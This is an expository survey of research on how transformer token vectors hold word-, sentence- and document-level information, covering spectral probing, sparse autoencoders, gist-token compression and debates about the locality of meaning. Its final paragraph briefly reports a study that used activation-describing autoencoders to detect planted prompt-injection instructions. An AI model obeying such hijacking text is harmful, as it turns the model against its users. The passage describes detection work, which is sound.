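Their method follows one dimension at a time across the tokens of a text. Suppose its values at four tokens are 1, 1, 3 and 3. The average is 2, so the sequence is the sum of a constant part, 2, 2, 2, 2, and a remainder, −1, −1, 1, 1. The *discrete cosine transform* splits the remainder further, into waves that change faster and faster. With *N* tokens numbered from 0, it gives each wave *k* a coefficient:

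*f*(*k*) = Σₙ *x*(*n*) cos[π/*N* × (*n* + ½) × *k*]

When *k* is 0, the cosine is always 1, so the coefficient is the sum of the values. The four coefficients here are 8, −2.61, 0 and 1.08. Rescaling them and multiplying each by its wave gives parts that add up to the original sequence:

| Part | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0 (average) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *k* = 1 (slow) | −1.21 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 1.21 |
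| *k* = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *k* = 3 (fast) | 0.21 | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.21 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Filtering the sequence means dropping some of these parts and adding up the rest. Keeping only the first two gives 0.79, 1.50, 2.50 and 3.21, a smoother version of the original. Keeping only the first replaces every token's value with the average, which is mean pooling.

Tamkin and colleagues divided the frequencies into five bands and filtered each of BERT's 768 dimensions in the same way. The last column shows how many tokens each wave takes to complete a cycle in a 512-token text.

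| Band | *k* | Intended scale | Tokens per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 130–511 | Word | 2–8 |
| Mid-high | 34–129 | Clause | 8–30 |
| Mid | 9–33 | Sentence | 31–114 |
| Mid-low | 2–8 | Paragraph | 128–512 |
| Low | 0–1 | Document | 1,024 or no change |

The formula gives these cycle lengths as 2*N*/*k* tokens. The paper's figures are about a quarter as long, apparently because of an arithmetic error. A wave stays positive or negative for half a cycle, so the mid band picks out stretches of roughly 16 to 57 tokens. That is about one long sentence or a few short ones, so the band names are only approximate.

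### Which band suits which task

Tamkin and colleagues trained linear probes on frozen BERT vectors for three tasks. They discarded [CLS] and made each prediction from the filtered vector of one ordinary token.

| Property to predict | Texts | Best band | Compared with unfiltered vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech of the token | Penn Treebank | High | Worse |
| Speech act of its utterance | Switchboard conversations | Mid | About the same |
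| Topic of its document | Posts from 20 newsgroups | Low | Much better |

Each property was easiest to read in a band close to its own scale. The pattern for predicting masked words, BERT's main training task, was most like the one for part of speech, so that task evidently depends mostly on nearby words.

*Spectral Probing* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) repeated the experiment, and accuracy for topic was 41.3% with unfiltered vectors and 71.2% with the low band. Only the unfiltered score shows what a probe can read from a single token. Filtering blends neighbouring positions, so 71.2% is not the share of tokens that held the topic. Suppose a dimension records the topic at only one of four tokens, with the values 0, 0, 0 and 4. Keeping only the average gives 1, 1, 1 and 1. A probe can now read the topic from any of the four vectors, although three of them originally held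 nothing about it.

Those unfiltered scores are well above the roughly 5% expected from guessing among 20 newsgroups. Tamkin and colleagues' own score was 28.9%, or 32.2% after they trained BERT further on Wikipedia text. Many ordinary tokens therefore indicate the topic of their document, but some of that information may come from the word itself rather than its context. For example, "orbit" suggests a newsgroup about space in any sentence, and neither study reports a comparison with context-free word vectors.

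The unfiltered score for speech acts was 41.8%, and it rose to 47.1% after the extra training. Plain statements are so common in conversation that a probe could do fairly well by always guessing "statement". The paper gives no score for that strategy, so it is hard to tell how much information about the speech act a single token carries.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues replaced the five fixed bands with a filter that learns how much of each frequency to keep. For part of speech it reached 95.9%, almost the same as the unfiltered vectors and 5.2 points above the best fixed band. It favoured high frequencies but kept some low ones, probably because some words are ambiguous without the rest of the sentence. They then tried seven tasks in six languages with multilingual BERT. These are the average accuracies in percent:

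| Task | Unfiltered | Learned filter |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.4 | 92.5 |
| Grammatical relation between words | 78.6 | 79.3 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 88.0 | 88.1 |
| Whether an answer fits a question | 62.9 | 67.1 |
| Sentiment of a review | 57.4 | 64.3 |
| Topic of a review | 27.1 | 37.2 |
| Whether one text follows from another | 44.1 | 56.3 |

Filtering hardly changed the first three scores, which concern individual words, but clearly raised the other four, which concern whole texts. For sentiment, topic and inference, the filter kept mostly low frequencies. As with averaging, the improvement is consistent with tokens holding either noisy copies of the same information or complementary parts of it.

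### Giving each scale its own dimensions

Tamkin and colleagues suggest that in BERT the information for these tasks "may be distributed across all neurons, rather than specialized in particular ones". By "neurons" they mean the dimensions of a token's vector, not token positions.

They tried to make the dimensions specialise by adding a *prism layer* after BERT's last layer. It divides the 768 dimensions into five groups and applies a different filter to each, so one group can change only slowly across the text and another only quickly. They trained the altered model for 50,000 steps to predict masked words, and gave an ordinary BERT the same extra training for comparison. The table gives accuracy in percent, including scores for probes that read only the slowest or fastest group.

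| Task | BERT | BERT with prism | Slowest group only | Fastest group only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 32.2 | 51.0 | 45.1 | 5.3 |
| Speech act | 47.1 | 54.0 | not reported | not reported |
| Part of speech | 95.9 | 94.4 | 16.8 | 84.1 |

The groups specialised almost completely in topic and part of speech. The fastest group predicted topic no better than chance, while the slowest group, with a fifth of the full vector's dimensions, came within six points of the full vector's score.

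In the altered model, the final vectors of single tokens do hold the topic, but the model's prism layer put it there by blending positions with a fixed formula. The experiment therefore shows that one vector can carry information at several scales with little loss of part-of-speech information, but not that ordinary BERT arranges its vectors this way.

The altered model also made better use of distant text. When Tamkin and colleagues masked 100 tokens in a row, the altered model gave the missing words higher probabilities than ordinary BERT did. A model with a prism layer after every BERT layer did less well, scoring 45.2% on the topic task. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that removing frequencies deep inside the network reduces what it can compute.

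### Sparse autoencoders

More recent work looks for the slow and fast parts of a vector without filtering it. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rewrite a token's vector as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item, called a *feature*, has its own direction, **d**ⱼ. The network's encoder reads the vector **x** and computes how active each feature is, *f*ⱼ, with nearly all of these values at zero. Its decoder then adds up the active features:

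**x** ≈ Σⱼ *f*ⱼ**d**ⱼ + **b**

Here **b** is a constant vector. Training adjusts the network to bring the sum as close as possible to the original vector. The autoencoders described here have about 16,000 features, of which about 20 are active at a typical token.

A token's vector can hold information at several scales if it combines features that apply to different lengths of text. In a movie review, the vector at "film" might be 3 times a feature for singular nouns plus 2 times a feature for text about cinema. The noun feature would switch off at the next word, while the cinema feature could stay active for the whole review.

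Many features that sparse autoencoders find are very local, such as one for "The" at the start of a sentence. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute this to training that treats each token as unrelated to its neighbours. They reserved 20% of the features for high-level information and trained those to reconstruct as much of the vector as possible. The other 80% reconstructed the rest.

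They also added a term to the training loss that compares each token's high-level features with those of the previous token in the same text, and with those of tokens from other texts. In one direction of the comparison, the loss for a token is:

−log [exp(*s* for its own text) / Σ exp(*s* for each text)]

Here *s* is the cosine similarity. Suppose there are two texts, and a token has a similarity of 0.9 to the token before it and 0.1 to the token from the other text. The loss is then 0.37. If the high-level features were identical everywhere, both similarities would be 1 and the loss would rise to 0.69. Training therefore rewards features that stay the same within a text but differ between texts.

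This comparison happens only during training. Afterwards the encoder processes one token's vector at a time, so anything it detects must be in that vector. Sparse autoencoders of this kind avoid the blending that makes filtered scores hard to interpret.

Bhalla and colleagues tested the temporal features on exam questions in two decoders, Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2b. Probes on these features were clearly better than probes on other autoencoders' features at identifying a question's subject and which question a token came from, and about as good at identifying parts of speech. The temporal features also reconstructed the vectors almost as well as the two standard designs did, accounting for 94% of the variance in Pythia compared with 95%.

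The high-level and low-level features revealed parts of speech about equally well, so the separation was incomplete. It also depended on the training setup. With half the features in the high-level group, accuracy in Pythia rose by 0.09 for identifying the question and fell by 0.08 for parts of speech. Comparing each token with a random earlier one, instead of the previous one, had a similar effect.

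Two groups are also too few to separate a sentence's speech act from its document's topic, because both last longer than a word. Bhalla and colleagues suggest adding groups for sentences, paragraphs and books, but have not tested this.

### Where the slow part comes from

A feature might stay active because the model carries information forward, or because new words keep activating it. In a film review, "actor", "scene" and "director" could each activate a feature for cinema without help from earlier text. Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated texts end to end and saw some features from one text remain active in the next. Nothing obvious in the new text would have activated them, so Gemma's vectors probably still carried information from the old one.

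In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a token's vector can be rebuilt from a weighted sum of earlier tokens' vectors. With 500 earlier tokens, the sum accounted for up to 80% of the variance. This is consistent with vectors repeating much of what earlier ones contain, but it does not show that the repeated part is meaningful, because some of it may be a component that most vectors share regardless of the text.

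Lubana and colleagues then built an analyser that divides each vector into a part it can predict from earlier tokens and a new part. They used CKA to compare each part with the slower and faster halves of the original signal.

| Description of the vectors | Similarity to slow half | Similarity to fast half |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Standard sparse autoencoders | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

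Standard autoencoders therefore described the fast half better than the slow half. In web text, the predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction's length but explained 17% of the variance by itself, while the new part explained 66%. So a vector can get most of its length from what it shares with its context and still differ from other vectors mainly in its new part.

The slow part can reflect events and the structure of a single sentence, as well as topic. In stories, the predictable part was similar for tokens from the same event and changed between events. In garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boat", it grouped the words according to the correct reading, with "man" as the verb, while standard autoencoders grouped them according to the misleading one. But the analyser uses attention over earlier vectors to calculate the predictable part, so these results, like those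 from filtering, don't show what one token's vector holds by itself.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, found that even with standard autoencoders, after a feature had been active at one token, later vectors continued to point partly in its direction. This persistence faded faster in a text assembled from sentences of different documents. If it came only from the model carrying information forward, mixing documents should have made little difference, so some of it probably comes from new words on the same topic.

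Their own autoencoder learns how long each feature should last instead of assigning features to groups in advance. Each feature has a running state, *h*, which combines its previous state with its activity at the current token, *a*:

*h*(*t*) = λ*h*(*t* − 1) + (1 − λ)*a*(*t*)

If λ is 0, the state depends only on the current token. If λ is 0.9, the state halves in about seven tokens without new activity, and at the upper limit of 0.999, halving takes about 700 tokens. After training, most features decayed quickly and a few decayed slowly. A probe on the slowest-decaying features identified the current subject of a text nearly as well as a probe on features the researchers had chosen using the subject labels.

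That probe reads the running state, which contains activity from earlier tokens, so it too can succeed even when the current token's vector holds little about the subject. The features' activity at each token is better evidence, because the encoder computes it from that token alone. Slow features were active unusually often at punctuation and conjunctions, and fast ones at nouns. This fits the evidence that punctuation often holds context, although Luo and colleagues point out that where a feature is active does not show what it encodes.

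Luo and colleagues also trained temporal autoencoders of Bhalla and colleagues' design, and found that the two preset groups of features, high-level and low-level, did not differ clearly in how long they persisted. The two studies' results for Pythia also conflict. On a measure of how abruptly features change, where lower is smoother, Bhalla and colleagues reported 0.09 for high-level features and 0.17 for low-level ones, while Luo and colleagues found 0.18 and 0.11. For Gemma, both reported 0.10 for high-level features and 0.15 for low-level ones. The preset division may therefore work in some models or training runs and not in others.

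### Do different layers handle different scales?

A model could also divide the scales between its layers, with early layers handling words and late ones handling documents. Zhang, Dong and Xu (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models*, propose that layers form a local segment for words, an intermediate segment for syntax and sentence meaning, and a global segment for discourse. They argue that a network with limited capacity cannot keep both fine detail and long-range themes at the same depth, so it does best to switch from one to the other in stages. They describe this argument as heuristic rather than a formal derivation.

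They looked for the boundaries in eight Llama and Qwen models. For each pair of neighbouring layers, they measured how much the vectors, the accuracy of seven probes and the attention patterns changed. They combined the three signals and found two main peaks in every model. In the Llama models, the first boundary came 31–41% of the way through the network and the second 69–81%. In the Qwen models, the first came at 5–25% and the second at 23–86%.

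The positions of these boundaries are very uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues resampled their data, the 95% intervals in seven of the eight models were between 17 and 60 layers wide. In Llama-2-7B, each interval covered 22 of the 32 layers. The three signals also gave conflicting positions. In the 80-layer Llama-3-70B, they put the second boundary at layers 77, 55 and 28.

There is also little evidence that the segments do what their names suggest. Zhang and colleagues named them after finding the boundaries, and only one of the seven probes, for a sentence's place in its paragraph, tested for information about anything larger than a sentence. When they added noise to each segment in turn, the local segment was the most sensitive in four models, the intermediate one in three and the global one in one. The detected boundaries did no better than randomly placed ones, but that comparison used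 only 20 trials and could easily have missed an advantage.

More evidence supports the weaker claim that some kinds of information tend to become readable earlier than others. Acevedo and colleagues, who studied syntax and meaning in DeepSeek-V3, describe an emerging consensus that syntactic processing comes before semantic processing, and their results partly confirm it. But *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review of research on syntax, describes this kind of progression as gradual and overlapping, without separate modules.

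Information about larger stretches of text can also be easiest to read before the final layers. *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set* (2025) tested how accurately the relations between parts of a text can be read from each layer. Accuracy for relations that organise the text or manage its topic was highest at around layers 5 to 15, in the early to middle part of the network, and fell in later layers. If the final layers specialised in global information, accuracy should have risen there instead.

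Zhang and colleagues also averaged the vectors of all tokens before comparing layers, so the boundaries they found cannot show what changes at any one token. Bhalla and colleagues recovered both subjects and parts of speech from the same token vectors at layer 12 of Gemma, so a single layer can carry information at more than one scale.

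## What happens when a model is trained to put a sentence into one token?

Most of the models discussed so far could store sentence-level information at any token. To test whether one token can hold a sentence, researchers can train a model that must store the sentence in that token. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (Mu, Li and Goodman, 2023) introduced the usual method, which adds a *gist token* after a prompt and changes the attention mask so that later tokens can attend to the gist token but not to the prompt. The aim was to save memory, since a decoder normally stores keys and values for every earlier token.

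Mu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to follow instructions after compressing each prompt into one "gist" token. The prompts averaged 20 to 26 tokens. ChatGPT compared the model's answers with those of a model that could read the full prompt. On new prompts, the gist model won 49.7% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality. A model that received only the prompt's most distinctive keyword won 29.3%, and one that received no prompt won 25.4%. The gist token therefore held much more than the prompt's topic.

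### The mask for two sentences

Suppose the text is "Ann won. She smiled." with the sentence token S1 after the first sentence and S2 after the second. Each row of the table shows which tokens one token can attend to. A tick marks a token it can attend to, and a cross marks one that the new mask hides. Blank cells are later tokens, which the causal mask already hides.

| | Ann | won | . | S1 | She | smiled | . | S2 |
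|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | ✓ | | | | | | | |
| won | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | | |
| . | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | |
| S1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
| She | × | × | × | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| smiled | × | × | × | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| . | × | × | × | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| S2 | × | × | × | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The first sentence can affect the second only through S1. At "She", the model has to predict "smiled", and the fact that Ann won makes that word more likely. The model can use this fact only if S1 holds it, so training the model to predict the next word also trains it to store in S1 whatever helps predict later words.

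S1 has a vector at every layer, and later tokens can read all of them. In LLaMA-7B, that means 32 sets of keys and values, so "one token" is a whole column of the grid rather than a single cell. The mask makes S1 necessary by design, because later tokens cannot read the vectors at "Ann" and "won". Those vectors may still hold the same information, and a probe might find it there. The experiment tests whether S1 can be sufficient.

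### A token after every sentence

Tarasov, Goncharova and Kuznetsov (2025), in *Sentence-Anchored Gist Compression for Long-Context LLMs*, applied this mask to Llama-3.2-3B. They placed one, two, four or eight sentence tokens after every full stop, exclamation mark and question mark, and trained a separate model for each number. The training used about 4 billion tokens of web text and rewarded only next-word prediction. These are the final models' scores on long texts:

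| Sentence tokens per sentence | Recalling a specific item | Answering questions | Answering with citations | Learning from examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 100 | 37.3 | 30.0 | 68.2 |
| 1 | 3 | 33.9 | 17.9 | 32.8 |
| 2 | 46 | 34.5 | 18.1 | 71.2 |
| 4 | 96 | 33.4 | 20.9 | 63.2 |
| 8 | 98 | 33.5 | 22.9 | 64.6 |

With one token per sentence, the model kept about nine-tenths of its question-answering score but could recall almost nothing exactly. Heavier compression does not explain the recall failure, because each sentence token stood for about 18 ordinary tokens in the recall texts, compared with about 31 in the question-answering texts. Using four tokens per sentence, each standing for about 4.4 ordinary tokens, nearly restored exact recall. Together, the four tokens must have held information that a single token did not hold under the same training.

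When Tarasov and colleagues tested their method on four short multiple-choice benchmarks, using one token per sentence lowered scores by 4 to 9 points, and even using eight lowered them by about 3 to 4. Their claim that the method compresses text two to eight times without significant loss is more favorable than these results support.

The position of the sentence tokens also mattered. In the test of learning from examples, each example was a question followed by a numbered label, originally with no full stop after the label. The next sentence token therefore came after the following question, so the model compressed the label together with the wrong question. Adding a full stop after each label nearly doubled the score.

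### Keeping nearby words visible

In SepLLM, Chen and colleagues used a milder version of the mask that hides only distant words, and the text's own separators serve as sentence tokens. They ran the tests without retraining described earlier, and also trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model from scratch with this mask. The table gives that model's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage and at answering science questions.

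| What the model could read, besides the first few tokens | Last word | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Every earlier token | 33.3% | 81.5% |
| 64 nearest tokens | 26.7% | 75.8% |
| 64 nearest tokens and all separators | 29.0% | 80.1% |
| 128 nearest tokens and all separators | 33.2% | 82.6% |

Adding the separators recovered about a third of the loss on the first task and three-quarters on the second. Some of this gain may come from keeping more tokens, since the version with separators stored about 25% of the text's keys and values, compared with 15% for the version without them.

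*Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) tested a similar design on a larger scale, with a summary token after every eight tokens instead of every sentence. About 1,000 nearby tokens stayed visible. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model adapted to the new mask scored 84.8 on a retrieval benchmark at 16,000 tokens, compared with 89.1 for full attention. At 128,000 tokens it scored 66.8, compared with 65.9. A 1.9-billion-parameter model trained from scratch did worse with summary tokens than with full attention at every length. The report's best results came from a hybrid in which a quarter of the layers could still attend to every token, so those results are not evidence that the summaries were sufficient.

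### One vector from a middle layer

The *Thought Gestalt* model, from *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (Borazjanizadeh and McClelland, 2025), has a much narrower bottleneck. It is a 12-layer decoder that processes one sentence at a time. At the end-of-sentence token, it takes that token's vector from layer 7, applies a linear map and stores the result in a memory of up to 40 sentences. Half of the layers attend to words in the current sentence and the other half to this memory, so each earlier sentence is available only as a single vector of 768 numbers.

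The model learns what to put in the vector from predicting words, without a separate training task. When it mispredicts a word, the training signal passes back through the memory and adjusts the weights that produced the earlier sentence vectors. In models trained on 30 million tokens, blocking this signal raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 29.8 to 35.0. Taking the vector from the last layer instead of layer 7 raised it from 29.8 to 30.3.

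Borazjanizadeh and McClelland compared their model with versions of GPT-2 that they trained on the same 50 million tokens of Wikipedia text.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Thought Gestalt | 23.2 |
| GPT-2 with markers at sentence boundaries | 23.7 |
| GPT-2 | 24.0 |
| Thought Gestalt with 25-token spans instead of sentences | 24.7 |
| GPT-2 with a gist-style mask | 31.9 |

Thought Gestalt predicted text slightly better than ordinary GPT-2, even though it could not read the words of earlier sentences. GPT-2 would need an estimated 5–8% more training data to match it. But the improvement may not come from compression. When the model processes the next sentence, its memory also feeds a vector from layer 7 into earlier layers, which gives the model steps of computation that GPT-2 lacks.

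The poor result for the gist-style mask supports this explanation. In that model, an early layer could read only what the sentence token held at that depth, before the model had finished combining the sentence's information. In Thought Gestalt, every layer that reads the memory receives a finished summary vector. When Borazjanizadeh and McClelland placed these vectors in the text sequence instead of a separate memory, perplexity rose only from 29.8 to 30.2 in the 30-million-token models. The main advantage seems to come from finishing the summary before any layer reads it.

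They conclude from the result for fixed spans that sentences are better units to compress than arbitrary stretches of text. Another possible reason for the result is that a fixed span often ends in the middle of a phrase, so the model has to predict the next word without direct access to the words just before it. This is less of a problem at sentence boundaries.

The sentence vectors were less useful for exact copying. After "The son of Michael is John", GPT-2 gave a higher probability than Thought Gestalt to completing the same sentence again. On the reversed prompt, "The father of John is", Thought Gestalt improved faster than GPT-2 with more data, but after 50 million tokens it still gave the wrong name about three times the probability of the right one. All these models are tiny by current standards, so the small advantage in perplexity might disappear in larger models.

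### What resists compression

In *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B with gist tokens spread evenly through the text and compared tasks at several levels of compression.

| Ordinary tokens per gist token | Questions about long documents | Exact recall |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 41.6 | 93.9 |
| 4 | 40.3 | 40.6 |
| 8 | 40.2 | 26.9 |
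| 16 | 40.4 | 13.8 |
| 32 | 37.6 | 11.9 |

The model could still answer questions when it had lost most of the exact wording, as in Tarasov and colleagues' results. Deng and colleagues also trained a large decoder to rebuild the text from the gist tokens. It recovered 77% of the original tokens when each gist token stood for four of them, but only 10% when each stood for 32.

Gist tokens preserved unexpected content less reliably. Deng and colleagues took documents about a particular subject and inserted a sentence giving the "special" food or number of either that subject or an unrelated "Mr. Tree". With eight tokens per gist token, the model retrieved the food 51% of the time when the sentence was about the subject and 36% when it was about Mr. Tree. For eight-digit numbers, the figures were 69% and 59%. With four tokens per gist token, the difference disappeared.

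The models preserved numbers better than words with eight tokens per gist token, but slightly worse with four or 32. When they had to copy a 32-digit identifier, their accuracy fell by more than half between the first four digits and the full string, while a model with full attention copied both equally well. *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs* (2025) found that tokens from another method, xRAG, mostly captured a passage's general topic and often lost dates and numbers. In an example from Mu and colleagues, a gist model lost part of the wording when choosing a news category from a list, answering "Culture" instead of "Arts & Culture".

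Next-word training may explain much of this pattern, because a document's topic helps predict thousands of later words, while an identifier helps only if the text repeats it. When Deng and colleagues added a training term that rewarded the model for reconstructing the original text, exact recall rose from 40.6 to 62.0 at the lowest level of compression. The change helped much less at the highest level, where recall rose only from 11.9 to 13.1.

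### Lack of room or lack of training

A vector can hold far more text than these models managed to store. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) adjusted an input vector separately for each text until a language model could reproduce the text from it, and fit up to 1,568 tokens in one vector. A sentence token, by contrast, has to work on new text in a single pass. The main limit on sentence tokens therefore seems to be how well a model can learn to write and read them, rather than the size of the vector.

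*Progressive Cramming* (2026) found that in SmolLM2 and Pythia models, a vector crammed with text received a great deal of attention in the same layers where the first token normally acts as a sink. A vector can therefore attract heavy, sink-like attention and still hold a long text.

In *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting*, Petrov, Sandler and colleagues (2025) showed that gist tokens can fail even without compression. They gave Gemma 2 2B one gist token for each token of text, so the model could in principle have copied everything. On two of six datasets, it did little better than a model that had not seen the text. Averaging small groups of neighbouring vectors usually worked much better, with about half as many errors on three of the datasets.

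Petrov and colleagues suggest several reasons for the loss. A gist token uses one layer to collect what an earlier layer produced, so later tokens receive the information one layer late. The same weights must also learn to copy the text without losing their ability to answer questions about it. Correcting the delay alone helped little. *UniGist* (2025) instead attributes much of the loss to training on text divided into chunks, because most words can be predicted from their own chunk and training therefore does little to make the model use the compressed text. A low score for a sentence token is therefore only a lower bound on what it could hold with better training.

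Adding more tokens does not always add much information. *Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (2026) found that different gist tokens in one compression model attended to much the same parts of the text, and concluded that many of them were redundant. Similar attention does not prove that the tokens held the same content, since each token can transform the same input differently.

### How far this applies to ordinary models

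Training with a mask can make one token sufficient for a task, but this doesn't show that ordinary models store sentences this way. Ordinary training lets the model attend to every earlier word, so there is much less pressure to concentrate information in one token.

In their first stage of training, Tarasov and colleagues froze Llama and trained only the starting vectors of the new tokens. With one new token per sentence, the model scored 12.9 on question answering after this stage, compared with 33.9 after they had trained all of its weights. The original weights could therefore make only limited use of an added token. However, this stage used only about 0.1 billion of the 4 billion training tokens, so a longer first stage might have closed some of the gap.

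Models seem to need less training when the token is existing punctuation. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Llama-3-8B with the SepLLM mask, the instruction-trained version for only 200 steps and the base version for 500. Both then matched or slightly exceeded their original scores on math problems while keeping about 47% of the stored keys and values. This fits the evidence that models already gather some context at punctuation, although the models could also still attend to the 256 nearest tokens.

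Without retraining, the separators were much less reliable for exact facts. Chen and colleagues could usually retrieve a hidden fact this way, but in Tarasov and colleagues' recall test, Llama-3.1-8B scored only 10 with SepLLM, compared with 100 when the model could read every word. The two tests used different texts and settings, so success on one retrieval test does not show that a separator holds its whole sentence.

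## What do these findings imply about where meaning is located?

Researchers who train a sentence token decide in advance where the model must store a sentence. With an ordinary model they have to find out, and they usually start with a probe. Suppose a probe reads the negative sentiment of "The film was not good." from the vector at "film" in one of BERT's middle layers. It is tempting to argue as follows:

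1. A probe can read the negative sentiment from the vector at "film".
2. Whatever a probe can read from a vector, the vector represents.
3. What a vector represents is located at that vector's position.
4. Therefore, part of the sentence's meaning is located at "film".

The conclusion is an example of *locality of meaning*, the claim that the model holds a given piece of meaning at an identifiable place. Probing experiments support only the first premise, and whether they support even that depends on what counts as reading.

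### From reading to representing

If "a probe" means any possible probe, the opening premise is true but uninformative, because the argument of Pimentel and colleagues implies that such a probe would find the sentiment at "The" as well as at "film". The premise is informative only if the probe is limited, for example to a linear one, and the answer then depends partly on which probe the researcher chose.

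Philosophers disagree about whether a model's vectors represent whatever information can be read from them. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a long tradition of explaining representation as carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer about temperature. Probes matter a great deal on this view, because they detect information that a model's vectors carry. But smoke carries information about fire even if nobody sees it. And on the philosopher Fred Dretske's version of the idea, a state can carry the information that there is a fire only if there is one. If representing were only carrying information in this sense, no state could represent something falsely.

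In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed stricter conditions for saying that a language model represents a property. A pattern of activity must carry information about the property, and the system must use that information to perform its task. The pattern must also be able to misrepresent the property, so that what it represents, correctly or incorrectly, can explain the system's failures as well as its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) compares these conditions with its own.

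A probe on "film" tests only the first condition, and swapping in a vector from a favourable review would test the second. The sentence "The film was not bad." can show how to test for error. Suppose the vector at "film" has the pattern that usually goes with criticism, and the model calls the sentence criticism. If correcting the vector also corrects the answer, the vector misrepresented the sentence and the model relied on it. If the model had instead called the sentence praise, the error might be only in the probe.

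*Representation in large language models* rejects the requirement that error be possible, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain success or failure by themselves. For example, a model could represent the sentiment correctly and still go wrong at a later step. The paper also points out that Harding's conditions are relative to a task, which it considers best avoided in a general account of representation. This relativity affects where meaning is located, because on Harding's conditions the vector at "film" might represent the sentiment when the model classifies reviews but not when it translates them, even if the vector is the same in both cases.

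### Three senses of "located"

The premise linking representation to location has a different problem, because a model can represent a property without keeping it in exactly one place. Redundant information is in several places. In BERT and Electra, Nastase and Merlo could read a sentence's phrase pattern almost perfectly from a randomly chosen token, so it is as true to say that the pattern is at "film" as at "was". When information is complementary, the model holds the whole property but no single position does.

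The location of sentence-level information can mean where a probe can read it, where the model reads it from, or where one would have to delete it to remove it from the model entirely. In a hypothetical BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews, a probe at layer 6 could read a review's negative sentiment at "film", "good" and the full stop, but [CLS] might take the sentiment only from the full stop in the next layer.

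| Question about layer 6 | Answer for the negative sentiment |
|---|---|
| Where can a probe read it? | At "film", "good" and the full stop |
| Where does the model read it from? | The full stop |
| Where would one have to remove it to destroy it? | At all three, along with the information needed to compute it again |

Suppose a model judges the sentiment of "The film was not good." A probe might work equally well on the vectors at "film" and the full stop, even though changing the full stop's vector could change the verdict and changing the one at "film" would not. Erasing the sentiment at the full stop might make the model fail, but the sentiment would remain at "film" and "good". Erasing it at all three positions might still not be enough, because the vectors at "not" and "good" would still identify those words, and a later layer could combine them again.

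In a decoder, the causal mask rules out "film" as an answer to any of these questions.

Asking where meaning is located can mean asking where the information is held, where the model reads it, or where the model could rebuild it from. These questions have the same answer if one position holds the information, the model reads it there, and the model couldn't rebuild it from anything elsewhere. Training with a gist mask is meant to produce something like this, but even then the hidden words keep their own vectors. A clear claim about location therefore has to specify the layer, the kind of reader, and which of the three questions it answers.

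### Local and distributed representation

Researchers debated a related question about neural networks long before transformers. In "Distributed Representations" (1986), Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart contrasted distributed representations, which are patterns over many units, with local ones, in which one unit stands for one thing.

Their units correspond to dimensions of a vector, but the same contrast applies to token positions. Complementary information fits their idea of a distributed representation, because recovering it requires the pattern across several positions. Redundant information fits less well, because if "film" and the full stop each hold the whole verdict, the model has two complete representations of it rather than one spread over both tokens.

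Tim van Gelder argued in "What Is the 'D' in 'PDP'?" (1991) that a representation is distributed if it uses superposition, meaning that the same resources represent several things at once. Being spread over many units does not make it distributed. ("PDP" stands for parallel distributed processing, Rumelhart and McClelland's research programme.) The vector at "film" seems to be distributed in this sense, since its 768 numbers can jointly encode a noun, the judgement its sentence expresses and the topic of the document.

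A representation can therefore be distributed in van Gelder's sense and still occupy a single token position. But his account casts doubt on a different kind of locality, in which some numbers in the vector at "film" represent the word and others represent the sentence.

### What a defender of locality can say

Some information, however, is located in individual tokens, and word identity is the best example. Even in BERT's last layer, a trained map could usually recover a token from its own vector. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, editing one token's vector was often enough to make GPT-OSS treat that token as a different word.

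Tools that translate vectors into text give related evidence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains pairs of language models, each pair called a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA). One model describes the vector from a single position in a few short passages, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training rewards the first model when the rebuilt vector is close to the original, so the description should include whatever matters most in the vector.

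The informal post *some observations about nla explanations* applied an NLA for a Gemma model to 40,000 random tokens. In the chat texts, vectors at full words were easy to rebuild from their descriptions, and those at punctuation and spaces were hard. The final part of each description was about the current token, and deleting it harmed the reconstruction far more than deleting the rest. This suggests that a word accounts for much of the vector at its own position, while the vector at a full stop depends more on the surrounding text.

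Information about a passage can also stay close to it. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues had NLAs describe every position in texts that contained a planted instruction meant to hijack the model. Descriptions of positions inside the planted text mentioned the attack 13 to 66 times as often as descriptions of positions outside it.

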